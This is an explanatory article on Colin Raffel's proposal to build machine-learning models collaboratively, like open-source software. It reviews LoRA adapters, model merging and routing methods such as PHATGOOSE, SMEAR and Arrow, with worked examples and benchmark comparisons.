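# Colin Raffel's work on modular models and routing among specialized experts

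## Raffel's proposal to build models from many people's contributions

Colin Raffel is a computer scientist who studies how people working separately could build one large machine-learning model together. According to *Colin Raffel*, a biographical page from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Raffel is an associate professor at the University of Toronto, associate research director at the Vector Institute, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, and a faculty researcher at Hugging Face, which runs the main public website for sharing models. The page gives the lab's subject as "decentralizing, democratizing, and de-risking large-scale AI". In *De-risking and de-mystifying large-scale AI* (Davidson, 2026), Raffel says the work is motivated by worry about "concentration of power among resource-rich companies", and adds that the group has recently shifted more of its effort to risk as AI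 has become more capable.

### The 2021 essay

Raffel (2021) made the proposal in a December 2021 blog post, *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*. The post began by describing how most practitioners already worked. They took a model that someone else had *pre-trained* at length on a very large body of general data, and they *fine-tuned* it, or trained it a little further on a small dataset for a specific task. This works well, and the language model BERT alone had been downloaded tens of millions of times.

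Raffel complained that most researchers had no part in designing the popular models. Pre-training is expensive (one estimate for OpenAI's GPT-3 was $4.6 million), so small teams inside rich corporations had made most of them. Raffel also complained that a released model stayed unchanged until a better one replaced it. In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, a shorter version published in Communications of the ACM in 2023, Raffel wrote that people might instead want to update a model to improve its performance, correct biases and other bad behavior, or fit it to new problems.

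Raffel compared models with the programming language Python. If Python had never changed after its first release, it would have no sets or Unicode support, and it would lack thousands of bug fixes, most of them made by a loose community of volunteers. Programmers can collaborate on that scale because they have tools for it. Raffel looked for a counterpart to each tool that would work on a model's *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of lines of code.

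Open-source programmers share their work as patches, which are small, self-contained changes. But ordinary training adjusts every parameter of a model at every step, so a contributor has to send the whole model to share any change. Raffel pointed to several ways around this. With Yi-Lin Sung and Varun Nair, he had found that training as few as 0.5% of a model's parameters, chosen for their influence on its output, could perform about as well as training all of them. A contributor could also add a small trainable part to the model and leave the rest unchanged.

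When two programmers change the same lines in incompatible ways, they have a merge conflict. Two people who separately train copies of one model have a similar problem, because they end up with different values for the same parameters. Averaging the values works fairly well, but less so when the copies were trained on different kinds of data. Changes to separate parts of a model would not conflict, and this was much of Raffel's case for modular designs.

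Software maintainers also run automated tests before they accept a patch. The natural test for a pre-trained model is its performance after fine-tuning, but researchers usually measure that on dozens of tasks, each of which can take hundreds or thousands of training steps. Testing every patch this way could take too much computation. In the 2023 version, Raffel added a more basic difficulty, quoting the software researcher Christian Kästner, which is that people have to judge whether a model is "acceptable" because there is no "correct" to check it against. The analogy with software seems weakest here. A failed software test usually points to a bug, whereas if a patch gains two points on one task and loses two on another, the maintainers must decide whose task matters more.

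Version numbers are easier to adapt from software to models. A patch release would alter a few parameters without noticeably hurting performance on supported tasks, a minor release could change the model's architecture while keeping most of its parameters, and a major release could replace the model entirely. Raffel also imagined reusable modules. A core language model might take one for reading a new language and another for looking things up in Wikipedia, and each module would declare which versions it works with, as software packages do.

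An invented example combines these ideas. A university with little computing power releases version 1.0.0 of CLAMP, the Community Language Model Project, along with a set of tests. Two other organizations happen to train it further at the same time, and the maintainers merge both updates into version 1.0.1. Someone contributes a test on English by non-native writers, and the maintainers later reject a proposed smaller version of the model because it does badly on that test. Students add modules for more languages, which makes version 1.1.0. The maintainers also turn down a group that wants a model for source code, so the group maintains its own copy.

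CLAMP's contributors keep changing one shared model, and Raffel's group built a tool for that kind of work, Git-Theta, which tracks changes to parameters. In the group's narrower research on routing, everyone starts from the same *base model* and contributes add-ons without altering it, so contributions never overwrite one another. But the base model stays as frozen as the ones Raffel complained about in 2021, and an add-on made for one base model may not work on its successor.

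### Adapters and LoRA

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. Much of a layer's computation is multiplication by *weight matrices*, which are large grids of parameters. The vectors passed from one operation to the next are called *activations* and, unlike the parameters, they depend on the text.

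Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weight matrices, so every specialized copy is as big as the original. An *adapter* is a small set of extra parameters that a contributor trains while the base model stays fixed. The most common sort is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. Take one weight matrix W and an incoming activation u. The base model computes Wu. With LoRA the layer computes

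Wu + BAu

where A and B are two thin matrices and training changes only them. A squeezes the activation down to r numbers, B expands those r numbers back to full length, and the result is a correction to Wu. The number r is the *rank*. B starts out as all zeros, so the adapted model begins by behaving exactly like the base model.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million parameters. At rank 16, A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16, so together they have 131,072 trained parameters, less than 1% of the number in the matrix they correct.

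LoRA limits the correction, which can change the layer's output in only r independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task seldom needs more, and their experiments support this. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough where the full rank was 12,288. On GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 when LoRA trained 0.3 million parameters and 86.4 when full fine-tuning trained all 125 million. For sharing models, the storage saving matters most. In one setup, Hu and colleagues cut the file for a specialized GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred specialists plus the base model take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

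A LoRA for a whole model consists of many pairs of B and A matrices, often one pair for every weight matrix. A *module* is one of these pairs, the part of the adapter at one place in the base model. An *expert* is a model or adapter specialized to one task or domain, and a *library* is a collection of experts for the same base model.

The patch that Raffel wanted in 2021 more or less exists, and people share it freely. Muqeeth, Liu and colleagues counted over 17,000 adapters on Hugging Face in early 2024 (*Learning to Route Among Specialized Experts for Zero-Shot Generalization*). Liu, Je and colleagues put the number of LoRAs there at hundreds of thousands in 2026 (*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*). Somebody still has to combine these specialists to make a generally capable model.

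### Multitask training, merging and routing

Most of the problem would disappear if contributors shared their data, because one organization could then train a single model on all of it, which is called *multitask training*. This approach has worked well, particularly for *zero-shot generalization*, a model's ability to perform a task without having trained on examples of it. But Yadav, Raffel and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Model MoErging* that multitask training developed in settings where one party chooses the data, trains the model and deploys it for its own use. Contributors may want to keep their data private, and people who upload adapters seldom upload the training data with them. Researchers in this area therefore use multitask training mainly to measure how much full access to the data would help.

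*Model merging* combines the parameters of several models into one fixed model without pooling their training data. The simplest method is to average the parameters. The models generally have to share an architecture and a starting point, as fine-tuned copies of one base model do.

A plain average treats every parameter as equally important to every model. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, replaced it with a weighted one. Their weight is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output responds to a small change in the parameter. For one parameter in two models, with values θ₁ and θ₂ and Fisher information F₁ and F₂, the merged value is

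θ = (λ₁F₁θ₁ + λ₂F₂θ₂) / (λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each model counts overall. Suppose the values are 2 and 4, the models count equally, and the parameter matters nine times as much to the first model. The plain average is 3; the Fisher-weighted average is 2.2, close to the value that the first model depends on. Matena and Raffel derived the formula by treating each trained model as a bell curve over possible parameter values and looking for the values most probable under all the curves jointly. Fisher information sets how narrow each curve is. If every curve has the same width, the formula reduces to plain averaging.

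They tested the Fisher-weighted merge on sets of five fine-tuned BERT models downloaded from Hugging Face. On all three tasks it beat the plain average and did about as well as averaging the five models' predictions, with a fifth of the computation. Merging in a model from a different task, to borrow some of its ability, took roughly a sixth of the computation of fine-tuning, but the gains were uneven. When the added model had been trained on MNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary further training still worked better. In a test on scientific text, scores improved clearly on one of three datasets, from 70.5 to 73.2, and hardly changed on the other two.

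A more general drawback of merging a library of many experts is that every input has to share a single set of parameters. A model merged from a French expert and a chemistry expert, for example, uses the same compromise between the two to answer questions about either subject.

*Routing* keeps the experts separate. A *router*, which can be a simple rule or a small network, selects which experts process each input. Developers can add a new expert without changing the parameters of the others, and a specialist can process an input at its full ability instead of being averaged with other experts. However, whoever runs the system has to keep every expert available, and a good expert can go unused if the router selects the wrong one. Yadav and colleagues use the name "MoErging" for methods that reuse independently trained experts by adaptively selecting or combining them.

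### Why an ordinary mixture of experts does not fit

Large language models already use routing, in a design called a *mixture of experts*. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) describe the usual form in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*. In a standard layer, every token goes through the same sub-network. A mixture-of-experts layer has a pool of these sub-networks, called experts. In *top-k routing*, a small learned router scores the experts for each token and picks the k with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs using weights from the router. In their example, the layer has 128 experts and each token uses four, so the model can have many parameters while doing little computation per token.

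Unlike an adapter trained for French or chemistry, these experts have no assigned subject. The router and the experts learn together. The router's choices determine which tokens an expert trains on, and what the expert learns affects the router's later choices. This requires a single training run with access to all the experts and data, which scattered contributors do not have. The router also has not learned to score an expert that someone adds later. Developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly so that no expert becomes a bottleneck. Yadav and colleagues suspect that this would do harm in a library of independent experts, which makes sense because most specialists are of no use for most inputs.

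The experts in a mixture of experts are normally trained together, but they don't have to be. *FlexOlmo* (2025), by another group, describes a model whose experts are trained separately on closed datasets and then combined. Adding these experts to one trained on public data improved performance by an average of 41% in relative terms, and the combined model outperformed a standard mixture of experts that had unrestricted access to the data and used the same amount of training computation.

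Muqeeth and colleagues, whose paper introduced the routing method PHATGOOSE, studied a version of the problem in which people contribute adapters. Each contributor trains an adapter on a dataset of their choosing and shares the parameters but not the data. The method must not require much extra work from contributors or much further training once the adapters exist. Tasks that a contributor trained on are easy, because the model can fall back on that contributor's expert. But the combined model also has to improve on tasks that no contributor trained on. These have no expert or training set, and the router has only the current input to go on. A router would normally be trained on examples from all the experts' tasks, but nobody can collect those examples when contributors don't share their data.

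## How PHATGOOSE turns separately trained gates into a router

Muqeeth and colleagues designed PHATGOOSE (Post-Hoc Adaptive Tokenwise Gating Over an Ocean of Specialized Experts) to build a router without a shared dataset. Each contributor trains a small piece of the router on their own data, and whoever assembles the library puts the pieces together. In a February blog post, *On PHATGOOSE*, Raffel (2024) took sole responsibility for the name.

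Earlier methods mostly sent a whole query to one expert. In *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained 296 adapters as experts for the T5 language model. For each new task, they looked up the adapter whose training examples most resembled it. This method averaged 53.5 on eleven unseen datasets, compared with 51.4 for a model trained on multiple tasks. But the lookup often missed better experts in the library, since *oracle routing*, which picks the expert already known to score best on each dataset, reached 63.4.

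Muqeeth and colleagues also doubted that choosing one expert per query was the right goal. An ordinary mixture of experts chooses experts separately for each token at each layer, and they thought a library of adapters might perform better if routed the same way.

PHATGOOSE's problem setting has six conditions. Five are familiar by now, including setting aside tasks that already have an expert. The other is that each adapter has modules throughout the base model, so the router can choose between experts at many points.

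### Training a gate

A contributor first trains a LoRA in the usual way. The contributor then freezes everything, the base model and the LoRA alike, and puts a *gate* in front of each module. The gate is a vector v with as many entries as the activation u that enters the module. With the gate in place, the layer computes

Wu + BAu · sigmoid(v·u)

where v·u is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If v·u is large and positive, the module's correction BAu goes through at nearly full strength. If it is large and negative, almost nothing goes through. Every token meets the same v at a given module, but each token has its own activation, so the gate can open for one word and close for the next.

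The gate starts as all zeros. Since sigmoid(0) is 0.5, every correction begins at half strength. The contributor then trains only the gates for 100 steps, on the same data used for the LoRA. The LoRA took 1,000 steps in the experiments, so the gates add about a tenth to the training. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a gate adds only 4,096 parameters to the 131,072 in a rank-16 LoRA.

The module already works well on the contributor's task at full strength, so training tends to open the gate for that task, which it can do only by turning v towards the activations the task produces. Muqeeth and colleagues therefore expected each gate to become a rough description of the activations its module suits. The contributor has no data from other people's tasks, so this training doesn't compare experts with one another.

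The order of training matters because a module and a gate that train together can adjust to each other. If the gate lets through half of the correction, training could double the module's output instead of opening the gate. The module would do just as well on the contributor's own task, but v would hold little information for a router to use. When Muqeeth and colleagues trained both at once on a smaller T5 model, the average score on eleven unseen datasets was 5.6 points lower. Most of the drop came from Story Cloze, where the model picks the ending of a short story (60.6 instead of 90.6), and COPA, where it picks a likely cause or effect (57.1 instead of 73.1).

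### From gates to a router

Whoever builds the combined model now has, at each place where modules sit, one gate from every expert. When a token's activation u arrives there, the router does the following:

1. It standardizes u and every gate, which means subtracting the mean of the vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation.
2. It scores each module by the dot product of its standardized gate with the standardized activation.
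3. It keeps the two modules with the highest scores.
4. It divides those two scores by √n, where n is the number of entries in u, and turns them into weights with a *softmax*, which raises e to each number and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to one.

If the two chosen modules have weights w₁ and w₂, the layer's output is

Wu + w₁B₁A₁u + w₂B₂A₂u

Standardizing stops a gate from scoring higher just because its contributor's training produced large numbers. Multiplying all of a gate's entries by ten doesn't change its score. PHATGOOSE divides the score by √n because dot products tend to grow in size with the number of entries, n. Two unrelated standardized vectors typically have a dot product of around √n in size, and with thousands of entries, undivided scores would give nearly all the weight to whichever module came out slightly ahead.

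A small example has n = 4 and the activation (2, 0, 2, 0). Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1, so it standardizes to (1, −1, 1, −1). The library has three experts:

| Expert | Gate | Standardized gate | Score | Score/√n | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (3, 1, 3, 1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Chemistry | (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Law | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | −4 | – | not used |

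The French module's weight is e²/(e² + e⁰), or about 88%. The chemistry module gets the remaining 12% even though the dot product of its gate and the activation is zero. The sigmoid could switch a module off during gate training, but in the finished router the two weights always add up to one, so every layer applies some module's correction even if no expert in the library fits.

The router repeats this for each token at each layer. The largest system Muqeeth and colleagues built has 432 layers, with 166 experts to choose from at each, according to their conference slides. For a question in French about chemistry, the router could in principle choose the French expert for some words or layers and the chemistry expert for others.

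### Results on T5

Muqeeth and colleagues ran their tests on a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, a model family Raffel helped create. T5 was already old in 2024 and is far behind today's models, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing methods.

The group built two libraries, one with 36 LoRAs and one with 166. Each LoRA in the first was trained on one of the datasets used to train T0, a version of T5 trained on many tasks. Those in the second were trained on a larger collection of datasets called FLAN. The group trained every LoRA itself, at the same rank and with the same settings, so these libraries were much more uniform than a collection of strangers' uploads would be. The code is in the *PHATGOOSE Repository*, and the group shares the trained models on Hugging Face.

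The unseen tasks came from the eleven datasets held out from T0's training and from two selections from BIG-bench, a large benchmark written by many researchers. The group dropped eight BIG-bench datasets that T5 could not process, mostly because they contain emoji, curly braces or languages other than English.

*Retrieval*, one of the comparison methods, follows Jang and colleagues in choosing one expert for the whole query. A small separate model turns text into vectors. The system stores the vectors of 1,000 training examples per expert and sends each query to the expert with the most similar example. *Average activation*, another comparison method, replaces each trained gate in PHATGOOSE with the average of the activations that reach the module over 1,000 of the expert's training examples. Arrow, from another group, computes its gates from the LoRA's parameters. Plain averaging merges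 the whole library into one adapter. The best single expert is the one with the highest average across the evaluation datasets, so selecting it requires the evaluation results, as the oracle does.

| Method | T0 held-out, 36 experts | BIG-bench Hard, 36 | BIG-bench Lite, 36 | BIG-bench Hard, 166 | BIG-bench Lite, 166 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHATGOOSE | 56.9 | 34.9 | 37.3 | 35.6 | 35.2 |
| Arrow | 55.1 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 30.6 | 29.6 |
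| Average activation | 50.2 | 33.8 | 35.8 | 33.5 | 34.0 |
| Retrieval | 50.0 | 30.9 | 33.6 | 31.4 | 33.1 |
| Plain averaging | 45.4 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 34.0 |
| Multitask training (T0) | 51.6 | 34.9 | 36.6 | – | – |
| Best single expert | 52.8 | 32.3 | 39.9 | 34.6 | 38.6 |
| Oracle routing | 57.2 | 42.2 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 46.5 |

On T0's held-out tasks, PHATGOOSE beat multitask training by more than five points, even though no one had all the data, and came within 0.3 points of the oracle. Average activation differs from PHATGOOSE only in where the gates come from, so its score of 50.2 is good evidence that training the gates is worthwhile.

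PHATGOOSE's lead over Arrow is less solid because it comes entirely from COPA and Story Cloze. On the other nine datasets, Arrow averages 49.1 and PHATGOOSE 48.7. PHATGOOSE nearly matches the oracle, but the oracle's score depends on which experts it can choose from. Jang and colleagues' oracle, which had a larger set of adapters trained on nearly the same data, scored 63.4 on the same eleven datasets. The two groups' scores for T0 agree to within 0.2 points, so their tests seem comparable.

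The BIG-bench results are weaker, or "not as stellar", as Raffel puts it in his blog post. With 36 experts, plain averaging scored slightly higher than PHATGOOSE on BIG-bench Hard, at 35.3 against 34.9, so the post's claim that PHATGOOSE still consistently beat every other method for reusing experts is not quite right. On BIG-bench Lite, using the best single expert for everything would have beaten PHATGOOSE with either library, although nobody could have known in advance which expert that was.

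With 166 experts, PHATGOOSE outperformed every other method that didn't need to see the results. An oracle that picked the top-scoring expert after seeing the results scored about ten points higher on BIG-bench Hard and eleven points higher on BIG-bench Lite. Part of that gap is due to chance, since choosing the highest of 166 scores also selects for luck.

A larger library did not reliably help, which is more worrying for a project that depends on many contributors. PHATGOOSE's score on BIG-bench Lite fell from 37.3 to 35.2 as the library grew, and the score of every other method that works without hindsight fell too. The oracle's score rose from 43.5 to 46.5, so the larger library did contain better experts, but the routers did not select them. On BIG-bench Hard, PHATGOOSE gained 0.7 points, but only because its score on one object-counting dataset doubled from 20.4 to 41. Its average on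 the other datasets fell.

Muqeeth and colleagues noticed that with a larger library of experts, reasoning tasks tended to improve and knowledge-heavy ones tended to get worse. For example, the score for translation from an invented language dropped from 25.1 to 13.2. They suggest that reasoning benefits from combining more skills, whereas a knowledge question needs the few experts that have memorized the relevant facts, and those experts are a smaller share of the larger library.

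The table leaves out multitask training for the larger library because no fair comparison exists. The group lacked the resources to train its own multitask models. For the smaller library, T0 was a reasonable substitute because it was trained on the same collection of datasets. The closest public model for the larger library is FLAN-T5 XL, which scored 38.9 on BIG-bench Hard and 45.4 on Lite, well above PHATGOOSE. But its developers trained it on a different mixture of datasets, which they have not released, so the gap could come from better data as easily as from multitask training.

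Setting aside tasks that already have an expert also hides a weakness, because people can fall back on the right expert only if they know which task a query belongs to. Li, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Glider*, tested PHATGOOSE without that knowledge on the tasks used to train the 36-expert library. It averaged 61.4, against 69.6 when each task went to its own expert. They suspect that a single token's activation contains too little information about the overall task, and that wrong choices in early layers add noise to later ones. Gate training may make this worse, because each gate trains with only one adapter in the model, while in the combined model the activations that reach a later layer have already passed through other contributors' modules.

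There is little evidence on newer models. In *LoRA-Mixer*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested PHATGOOSE on Llama 3 8B with three datasets unlike those its experts had trained on. It scored 0.4 points above the base model on one, and 1.0 and 0.1 points below on the others. The test was small and run by the developers of a competing router, but it showed no gains like those on T0's tasks.

### Whether the experts combine their skills

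Muqeeth and colleagues hoped that PHATGOOSE would combine abilities from several experts, and they looked for signs of this in its routing. For each evaluation dataset, they calculated each expert's average routing weight across all tokens and modules. They then compared these averages with the oracle's choice using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If PHATGOOSE did well by finding the single best expert, its scores should fall as the divergence rises. The correlation was only −0.2, and they concluded that PHATGOOSE finds good routes that differ from the oracle's.

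This is suggestive, but the measure is crude. PHATGOOSE scored 96.3 on Story Cloze and zero on two of the BIG-bench Lite datasets, where the oracle also scored zero. Such large differences in difficulty could easily hide a relationship between routing and performance. Averaging over the whole model also discards information about which expert processed which token, where any combining of skills would show up.

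The dataset CB tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. PHATGOOSE almost never chose the oracle's expert there, yet it scored 71.7 to the oracle's 59.9. No single expert in the library could have scored above 59.9, so using several clearly helped. But Arrow, which has no trained gates, did even better at 73.6. Mixing experts may help on CB simply because their errors partly cancel out, even if the router hasn't found the right skill for each token. This could be tested by keeping the same two experts for a whole query and measuring how much of the gain disappears.

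Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested more directly whether skills can be combined. They trained one LoRA on invented facts about who is married to whom and another on where those spouses live, then asked where a person's spouse lives, which takes one fact from each LoRA. With only these two adapters in the library, accuracy stayed below 10%, even when they prompted the model to reason step by step. It improved when they added a third LoRA trained on the combined question, but the aim was to answer such questions without training on them. They tested plain averaging and Arrow but not PHATGOOSE, whose trained gates might do better. However, a gate only helps to choose between modules, and the difficulty seems to be that neither module works as one step of a longer chain.

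### Adapters without gates

Raffel sees the biggest limitation as the need for contributors to train the gates, which most people who upload adapters don't do. Yadav and colleagues also classify PHATGOOSE in their survey as a method that needs custom expert training. Training the gates takes little compute, but it requires the contributor's data, so nobody else can add them later. That rules out most of the adapters already on Hugging Face, which were much of the reason for wanting such a method.

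As a remedy, Raffel proposed moving the extra work to whoever collects the adapters. The collector would train further on their own data, which need not overlap with the data used to train the adapters. The group's slides from the 2024 ICML conference list a similar plan to fine-tune the router on a separate dataset, and another to recalibrate it when contributors update their adapters. Having the collector do the extra training would make ordinary uploads usable, but it would also bring back some of the centralization that the project was meant to avoid. The collector would need enough computing power to train a router over the whole library, and data varied enough to prepare it for tasks not specified in advance.

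Other groups have since trained routers in roughly this way. Li and colleagues froze five LoRAs from a public collection and trained the LoRA-Mixer router on 2,000 examples separate from the LoRAs' training data. It beat the individual LoRAs on four of five tasks, but all five were tasks the LoRAs specialized in, so the experiment did not test zero-shot generalization. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) also keeps its expert LoRAs frozen, and trains a shared router and a small additional LoRA on written reasoning generated by those experts.

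## Other routers, LoRA libraries and the MoErging survey

Before PHATGOOSE, Raffel's group worked on routing for the easier case in which one party holds all the data. *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* (Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel, 2023) introduced a router called SMEAR, which addresses a router-training difficulty that PHATGOOSE later avoided in a different way.

### SMEAR

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work when a router picks a single expert. If the router scores a French expert at 0.6 and a chemistry expert at 0.4, raising the first score to 0.61 doesn't change which expert runs. The output and the error stay the same, so there is no signal for how to adjust the scores.

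Developers usually get around this by estimating the gradient. REINFORCE picks experts at random according to their scores and rewards the router when the model does well, but its estimates are noisy. Top-k routing multiplies the chosen expert's output by its score, so the score has some effect on the error, but the router still gets no information about how the other experts would have done. Muqeeth and colleagues suspected that poor gradient estimates were why learned routers often perform worse than simple handwritten rules.

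SMEAR never chooses. It averages the experts' parameters, using the router's scores as weights, and runs the merged expert. For two experts with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, the output is

f(u, w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂)

where f is the computation that each expert performs on the activation u. In the example, the merged expert is 60% French and 40% chemistry. Raising 0.6 to 0.61 now changes the merged parameters slightly, and with them the output and the error, so gradient descent works without any estimates.

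Running every expert and averaging their outputs would also solve the problem, but it would take much more computation. With 8 experts and an input of 128 tokens, as in the group's tests on T5, a single expert takes 512 units of computation, SMEAR takes 528, and running all eight takes 4,096. SMEAR needs so little only because it builds one merged expert for the whole input. Building a new one for every token would take about as much computation as running all the experts, so SMEAR can't route token by token as PHATGOOSE does.

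The group tested SMEAR with T5 on the eight GLUE datasets and with an image classifier on DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles such as sketches and paintings. The hand-written rule sends each input to an expert assigned to its dataset or style.

| Method | GLUE | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| SMEAR | 81.6 | 62.0 |
| Hand-written rule | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| REINFORCE | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| Top-k, one expert | 78.2 | 60.0 |
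| Running all experts | 81.7 | 62.9 |

SMEAR beat the rule without being told which dataset or style an input came from. Its lead over the other learned routers on GLUE depends on one dataset, CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. On CoLA, SMEAR scored 33.8, REINFORCE 14.1 and top-k 2.0. Without CoLA, REINFORCE averages 86.6 and SMEAR 86.4. The DomainNet result is more convincing because SMEAR beat both methods on all six styles.

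SMEAR doesn't suit contributors who work separately, however, because its experts start from random values and learn together with the router. The group trained them on all eight GLUE datasets combined. PHATGOOSE avoids the gradient problem without pooling data. Each contributor trains a smooth gate on a single expert, and the router starts choosing between experts only after all training is finished.

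### Arrow

PHATGOOSE still needs contributors to train those gates. A router for ordinary uploads would have to work from the LoRA's parameters alone. *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (Ostapenko, Su and colleagues, 2024) proposed one called Arrow. Raffel did not co-write that paper, but Lucas Caccia and Alessandro Sordoni, who did, also wrote the MoErging survey with him and others.

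For an activation u, a LoRA adds the correction BAu to the layer's output. Some activations produce a large correction, while others of the same length produce almost none. Arrow finds the unit vector v for which BAv is longest. This is the *first right singular vector* of BA, and a computer can find it quickly without any data. Arrow uses v as the module's gate and scores an activation by the absolute value of v·u. It ignores the sign because v and −v produce corrections of equal length.

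The simplest case is a LoRA of rank one on activations with two entries. If A is (3, 4), then v is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) gets a score of 5. The activation (4, −3) has the same length but gets a score of 0, and the LoRA does nothing to it, because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0.

Arrow relies on the assumption that training makes a LoRA respond most strongly to activations from its own task. Ostapenko and colleagues found that a LoRA's corrections do tend to be larger on its own task. For each token at each layer, Arrow keeps the four LoRAs with the highest scores and turns the scores into weights with a softmax.

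It then averages the four A matrices and the four B matrices separately, and applies the result as one LoRA. This differs from adding up four corrections, because a product of averages differs from an average of products. In *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) found that the shortcut made little difference in the same library, and attributed this to the LoRAs having started from the same initial values. LoRAs trained independently by different people would usually start from different random values, and their matrices may also differ in size.

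### Clustering a library

Ostapenko and colleagues also studied how to build a better library when data can be shared. They sampled pairs of tasks, then trained one LoRA on each task and another on both. The more similar the two separate LoRAs were, the more joint training helped.

This led to *model-based clustering*, which trains a LoRA briefly on every task, measures how similar the LoRAs' parameters are, and sorts the tasks into groups with a standard clustering algorithm. It then trains one new LoRA on each group's combined data. The first stage takes 40% of the training steps and the second 60%, so the total computation is about the same as training one LoRA per task.

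They tried both ideas on 256 tasks from FLAN, mainly using Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters) as the base model, and repeated the tests on the larger Mistral 7B. The "private" library has one LoRA per task, as if 256 contributors had kept their data to themselves, while the clustered library has ten LoRAs in total. The scores are averages over ten tasks outside the training set, covering common sense, question answering, reasoning and programming.

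| Base model and library | Plain averaging | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 256 private LoRAs | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Phi-2, 10 clustered LoRAs | 67.1 | 67.4 |
| Mistral, 256 private LoRAs | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| Mistral, 10 clustered LoRAs | 64.6 | 63.9 |

Phi-2 scored 63.8 with no adapters and 65.6 after full fine-tuning on all 256 tasks at once. Arrow with the private library beat this joint training by a point without pooling data or training a router. The gain did not extend to BIG-bench Hard, where the routed private library scored 47.7, slightly below the unmodified model's 48.0.

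Routing helped the large library much more than the clustered one. On Phi-2, it added 1.8 points with the 256 private LoRAs but only 0.3 with the ten clustered ones, and on Mistral it made the clustered library worse. A likely reason is that a plain average of 256 LoRAs gives each a weight of 1/256, so the few relevant ones have little effect. Ten LoRAs that each cover a broad group of tasks lose less when averaged.

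Much of the benefit of clustering also seems to come simply from having a few broad LoRAs. When Ostapenko and colleagues sorted the tasks into ten groups at random, the plain average still reached 66.4, only 0.7 points below the clustered library. But any such grouping requires the tasks' data to be in one place, so contributors who keep their data private end up with a large library of narrow LoRAs, where a router helps most.

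Later results show that a small library can benefit from routing too. Lotfi and colleagues, who again include Caccia and Sordoni, trained a router for the ten clustered Phi-2 LoRAs on data from all 256 tasks. On test examples from those tasks, the router had a lower error than every method of merging the LoRAs or averaging their predictions, and came close to an oracle that knew which task each example belonged to. Chen and colleagues found that Arrow, with only two or three LoRAs, generally beat plain averaging on their questions about people's spouses. So Arrow's small gain on the clustered library may be partly due to a limit of Arrow, or to testing on tasks that none of the experts had trained on.

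Lotfi and colleagues also found considerable redundancy in the private library. On validation data, 58 of the 256 LoRAs were not the best in the library at their own training task, and a well-chosen 150 did as well as all 256 when each task went to its best expert.

Arrow and PHATGOOSE come from concurrent projects. The Phi-2 and Mistral scores above can't be compared directly with PHATGOOSE's scores on T5, since both the base models and the tests differ. Ostapenko and colleagues acknowledge that PHATGOOSE can work with adapters that aren't simple matrix products. Arrow's advantage is that it can use a LoRA whose creator did nothing to prepare it for routing.

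### The survey's taxonomy

Many groups were working on similar methods by 2024, often without knowing about one another. Yadav and colleagues tried to organize this work in a survey, revised in 2025. Their definition of MoErging excludes an ordinary mixture of experts, whose parts are trained together, and static merging, which produces the same combination for every input.

The survey classifies 29 methods by nine design choices about the experts, the routing and the application. The two choices about the experts are whether contributors must follow a special training procedure and whether they must share their data. The five about routing are what data the router learns from; whether it decides for each token, query or task; whether it decides separately at each module or once for the whole model; whether it uses all the experts or only some; and whether it combines their outputs or their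 parameters. The two about the application are whether the system is meant for tasks the experts know or for new ones, and how many examples the user has to supply.

Yadav and colleagues then sort most of the methods into four families by how they build the router:

- Embedding comparison turns text into vectors and picks the expert whose training data most resembles the query. Jang and colleagues' retrieval method works this way.
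- A trained classifier learns from examples which expert to use. Zooter, for instance, trains a small model to predict which language model's answer would get the best rating.
- Target-task tuning learns one set of weights for a particular task from examples of that task.
- The remaining methods don't explicitly train a router.

LoraHub, developed by Huang and colleagues, belongs to the third family. It picks 20 LoRAs at random from a library of about 200. It then uses a few labeled examples of a new task to search for a set of weights, one per LoRA, that makes the weighted average of the LoRAs perform well. The search is *gradient-free*, which means that it tries different weights and checks the results instead of computing gradients. LoraHub uses the same averaged LoRA for every query in the task. Ostapenko and colleagues got poor results with LoraHub when they adapted Phi-2 to new tasks,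 which they attributed to its adjusting only the weights in the average and not the LoRAs themselves.

LoraRetriever is an embedding-based router that routes whole queries. It trains a model to turn text into vectors, represents each expert by the average vector of a sample of that expert's training data, and selects the experts whose vectors are nearest to the query's.

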